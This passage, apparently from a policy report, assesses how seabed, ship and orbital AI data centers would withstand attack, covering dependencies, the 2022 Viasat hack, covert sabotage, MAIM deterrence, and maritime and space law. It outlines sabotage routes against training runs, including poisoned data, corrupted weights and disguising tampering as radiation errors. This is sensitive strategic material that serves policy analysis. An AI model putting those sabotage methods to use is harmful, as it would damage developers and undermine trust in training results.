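The table gives rough estimates of how long the computers could keep working if they lost each thing they depend on.

| Option | What it needs on land | How long computing could go on without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed site | Substation and cable landing | Hours or days, on backup generators |
| Seabed site | Port with barges and cranes | Months or years, as faults accumulate |
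| Moored barge | Grid connection | Hours or days, on backup generators |
| 50-megawatt ship | Port or tankers | A month on diesel, a year on a full cargo of LNG, two or three years with a reactor |
| Satellites | Ground stations | Weeks for training, almost no time for inference |
| Satellites | Launch sites and satellite factories | Years, with about 9 percent less computing power each year |
| All | Engineers and laboratories | Days or weeks for a very large training run |
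| All | Chip plants | Years, while rivals install better chips |

Seabed sites and moored barges would stop first, because they take their power from the shore. Backup generators could not run a one-gigawatt seabed site for long, since they would burn about 6.9 million liters of diesel a day even at the efficiency HiCloud claims for Lingang.

Satellites make their own power, so an orbital cluster could keep training for a while without contact with the ground, but it would stop receiving warnings about debris. SpaceX's satellites each make an average of about 27 avoidance maneuvers a year. Each maneuver removes only a small chance of a collision, so an owner might accept the risk for a few weeks. Inference would stop as soon as customers' requests could no longer reach the satellites.

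A lost ground station is fairly easy to bypass if there are enough others, since satellites can relay data by laser until it reaches one above a working station. According to NSDPI, China has signed 26 space cooperation agreements with other countries as part of an effort to set up 18 stations for tracking and commanding its satellites. Stations abroad make the network harder to destroy, but a host government can shut down a station on its territory.

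Launch sites are harder to replace. An owner replacing lost satellites with weekly Starship flights would depend on SpaceX's few launch towers. SpaceX's two new Starship factories, under construction when Forethought wrote in May, are in Texas and Florida. A few strikes on the towers and factories could end the replacement flights. But they are on American soil, and an attack there would be far more serious politically than one on a satellite.

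Every option also needs engineers. If the same small share of interruptions needed manual intervention as when Meta trained Llama 3, a gigawatt site would need an engineer's help about every day and a half. Engineers can do much of this work from any office with a connection to the site, so an attacker might find it easier to cut the connection than to stop them from working. If that happened at a data center on land, technicians inside the building could still step in.

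The laboratories hold the training code, the data and usually copies of the weights. Destroying the laboratories would not immediately stop a run in orbit, but the developer would struggle to test or use the finished model. No choice of site protects the chip factories, since every option uses the same chips. In the simulations of national AI programs described earlier, early attacks on chip factories caused much longer delays than attacks on data centers.

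Remote computing could still be useful when an attack on land cuts off the power grid or fiber network. NSDPI expects orbital data centers could keep some military AI running in that case. The best candidates are jobs that begin in space, such as analyzing satellite images, because they need little from the ground.

### The Viasat hack

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, without damaging the satellite. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network Cyber Attack Overview* explains that they broke into the ground network through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part that operators use to run the service, and sent commands to many customers' modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, and large numbers of modems across Europe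 went offline within about 45 minutes.

*Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited research center CCDCOE, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency counted at least 27,000 affected devices. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, but thousands of customers were still offline in May.

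An orbital data center that sold inference could be cut off from its customers in the same way while all its satellites kept working. Disabling modems would do little to a training run, which has no customers. The greater danger there is that an attacker who reached the control network could command the satellites to switch off chips or spoil the training. Viasat found no evidence that its attackers had interfered with the satellite, so the case shows only that attackers can get in through the ground network.

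It also shows that an operator can contain a breach. The hackers reached a consumer part of the network that another company ran for Viasat. Viasat's government customers on the same satellite were unaffected.

### Espionage and cyber sabotage

Moving the chips does little to stop espionage and covert sabotage, the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, because most of this activity takes place far from the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

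Remoteness helps mainly against attacks on local equipment, such as a nearby power plant, and against people who would need to enter the building. It offers less protection against other covert sabotage. An attacker could still tamper with the training data, corrupt the weights or gradients, interfere with the software that handles faulty chips, or recruit or blackmail an insider at a laboratory or a chip plant.

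Putting a data center in orbit may make sabotage harder to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which helps an attacker hide sabotage. At the error rate Google measured in its radiation tests, a gigawatt of chips in orbit would also produce about 9,000 silent errors a day, and deliberate corruption might be mistaken for them. The developer could rerun suspicious calculations on land, but it could not bring a suspect chip back to a laboratory.

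### Does remoteness invite attack?

So far, strike resistance has described what happens once an attack is under way. An owner also cares about the chance that a rival orders one. If that chance is D, and an attack would disable the site with probability A, the chance of losing the site is

D × A

Suppose a campus on land has a 10 percent chance of being attacked, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of disabling it. Its overall chance of being disabled is 8 percent. If a site at sea is twice as likely to be attacked, but an attack has only a 50 percent chance of disabling it, its overall chance is 10 percent. With these invented numbers, moving to sea lowers the risk of being disabled only if it makes an attack less than 1.6 times as likely.

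An attack might become more likely partly because it would kill few people or none. As a commentary published by the European Leadership Network puts it, "space systems don't have mothers". Shooting down an aircraft kills its crew and may force a government to respond, whereas shooting down a satellite destroys only expensive equipment. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This is only one case, and the drone was worth far less than a frontier data center, but it suggests that leaders consider whether an attack killed anyone.

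The commentary adds that people depend on satellites, so losing many of them could cause deaths indirectly, through failures in hospitals, power grids and food supplies. This dependence protects an orbital data center only if it runs services people need. The public might not notice the loss of one that only trains a model.

An attack on a data center on land would not necessarily kill many more people than an attack on one at sea or in orbit. Even a very large data center employs few people for its size, so a strike on a rural campus at night might kill only a handful. A ship has a crew, and a barge in a port may be close to a city. Of the alternatives to land, only seabed modules and satellites have nobody on board.

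Remote sites may also make it easier for an attacker to avoid blame. A broken satellite or seabed cable might be the result of an accident. Russia denied the Viasat hack, and the United States, Britain and the EU took 75 days to officially blame Moscow, which is three-quarters of a 100-day training run. However, a state that had openly threatened to stop a rival's AI project, as MAIM recommends, would be the obvious suspect.

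Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that the United States and China gain some protection by keeping most of their data centers within their own borders. Iran attacked American data centers in the Gulf and about a month later threatened a $30 billion data center in the UAE belonging to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project. It did not carry out that threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. These events are weak evidence about political cost, because Iran was already at war and its drones could not have reached the United States.

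### MAIM and building far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues base their advice to build data centers in remote areas on the Cold War, when the superpowers put missile silos and command posts far from large populations.

An attack that spares cities is easier to order. This matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which works only if states believe the threat of sabotage. A threat to destroy a data center in a desert is more believable than a threat to destroy one in a suburb. That is a drawback of remote sites for owners who want protection.

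*Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes the idea of a government-run "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. It describes a compound in the American desert and predicts that satellites could easily observe it, that China would be alarmed, and that the compound would be vulnerable to a preemptive attack. The chips and the project's purpose would cause most of the alarm, but the empty desert would do nothing to discourage a strike.

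The advice is still sound on humanitarian grounds, because people who live near a data center have no say in whether its owner races for superintelligence. A government could follow the advice within its own territory by building in a thinly populated area. An attacker would then have to strike its rival's homeland, which attacking a ship or a satellite would not require.

### The law at sea

An attack outside national territory can still break international law. The main rules for the sea are in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has never ratified but mostly accepts as customary law. The table compares the rules for the sea with those for orbit.

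| Location | Which state has jurisdiction | How close a rival may lawfully come |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial waters, up to 22 km from the coast | The coastal state | Ships may pass peacefully, but the state can temporarily close an area for its security |
| Economic zone, up to 370 km from the coast | The coastal state, over seabed sites and other installations | Up to 500 meters, if the state sets the largest usual safety zone |
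| Ship on the high seas | The state whose flag it flies | No fixed distance, but boarding is illegal with a few exceptions |
| Satellite | The state that registered it | No fixed distance |

A 500-meter safety zone offers little warning, since a vessel sailing at 10 knots would cross it in a little over a minute and a half. The rules for the economic zone also make concealment harder, because a state must announce that it is building an installation there and keep permanent warnings of its presence. In its territorial waters, a state only has to publicize dangers to navigation, so it could most easily hide a seabed site there without breaking the convention.

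On the high seas, only the flag state normally has the right to stop and inspect a ship. Exceptions include ships suspected of piracy or the slave trade and ships without a nationality, according to CCDCOE's *Law of the sea* and the convention. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are completely immune from the jurisdiction of other states.

The choice of flag would affect how well the law protects a data center ship. Many merchant ships fly the flag of a small country for tax reasons, and that country's government could let a rival board the ship or fail to object if the rival boarded without permission. A ship that switched between flags to confuse a pursuer could lose its nationality and, with it, most of its legal protection. Making the data center a government ship would give it full immunity but also make it look more like a military target.

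Legal protection matters only if somebody enforces it. In November 2023 Houthi fighters landed by helicopter on the *Galaxy Leader*, a Bahamian-flagged car carrier, took it to Yemen and held its 25 crew members for 14 months. A rival with a navy might prefer to seize a data center ship rather than sink it, to gain the chips and perhaps the weights of an unfinished model. The owner could set the computers to erase the weights if intruders came aboard, but the rival would still get the chips. Seabed modules and satellites are much harder to capture intact.

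### The law in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars any state from claiming part of space as its territory. But a state keeps jurisdiction and control over the satellites on its registry, and it must authorize and supervise what its companies do in space. An attack on a satellite owned by SpaceX would therefore concern the American government as well as the company.

Forethought warns that AI developers might exploit unclear jurisdiction in orbit to escape regulation. The treaty limits this by making a state responsible for every company's satellites. But it does not settle which national AI laws would apply to a model running in orbit, or stop a company from looking for a lenient state to register its satellites.

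The treaty has no equivalent of the 500-meter safety zone. A state must consult others before an activity that it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference, but merely flying a satellite close to another may not qualify. States must also follow the UN Charter, which bans the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. It is disputed whether destroying one unmanned satellite would entitle its state to respond with force.

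If debris from an attack on an orbital data center damaged a third country's satellite, the attacker might never pay for it. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state owes compensation for damage to another country's satellite only if it was at fault, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. The third country would have to show whose fragments hit its satellite and who was to blame, and there is no space court to hear the claim.

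### Reasons to hold back

The strongest reason for restraint is the risk of a wider war. The Lowy Institute warns that a state might interpret an attack on its orbital data center as part of a campaign against all its satellites, and that it might also respond on the ground. The European Leadership Network commentary notes that some countries can attack satellites but have none of their own, so retaliation against them would have to happen on Earth.

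The danger is greatest with satellites that warn of nuclear attack, because losing one could look like the start of a nuclear war. An orbital data center would not normally have that role. An owner could add military functions to make an attack riskier, but this would also strengthen the enemy's argument for treating the data center as a legitimate target.

According to the same commentary, fear of escalation will probably discourage large attacks on a country's satellites, and a well-timed attack on a few of them is more likely. Destroying a single training ship or satellite cluster would be a similarly small attack. The attacker could present it as a limited act, although debris might make that hard to believe.

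The Lowy Institute wants governments to settle the wartime status of orbital data centers before companies launch them. It argues that a purely civilian data center should be treated differently from one that directly supports battlefield targeting. It also calls for stronger accountability for debris, mandatory protection against cyberattacks, and crisis channels between states, cloud companies and satellite operators so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack.

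Crisis channels look useful and fairly cheap. The civilian category is harder to apply, because the same chips can serve office workers and an army on the same day, and an outsider could not easily tell which they were serving. The category would also do little to reassure a state that feared a superintelligence project, since an entirely civilian project could still threaten it. Another Lowy Institute proposal, that operators disclose which ground stations they depend on, would help regulators but also give attackers a list of targets.

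Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections so that rivals can tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and leave the ordinary services alone. Remote sites would be harder to inspect. A ship could return to port for an inspection, but nobody could enter a sealed seabed vessel without raising it, and inspectors could examine a satellite only before launch. The Outer Space Treaty requires stations on the Moon to be open to visits from other countries on a reciprocal basis, but it has no such rule for satellites. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative, that would check a project's code and report whether it complied without revealing its secrets. Such an inspector could in principle run on board a satellite.
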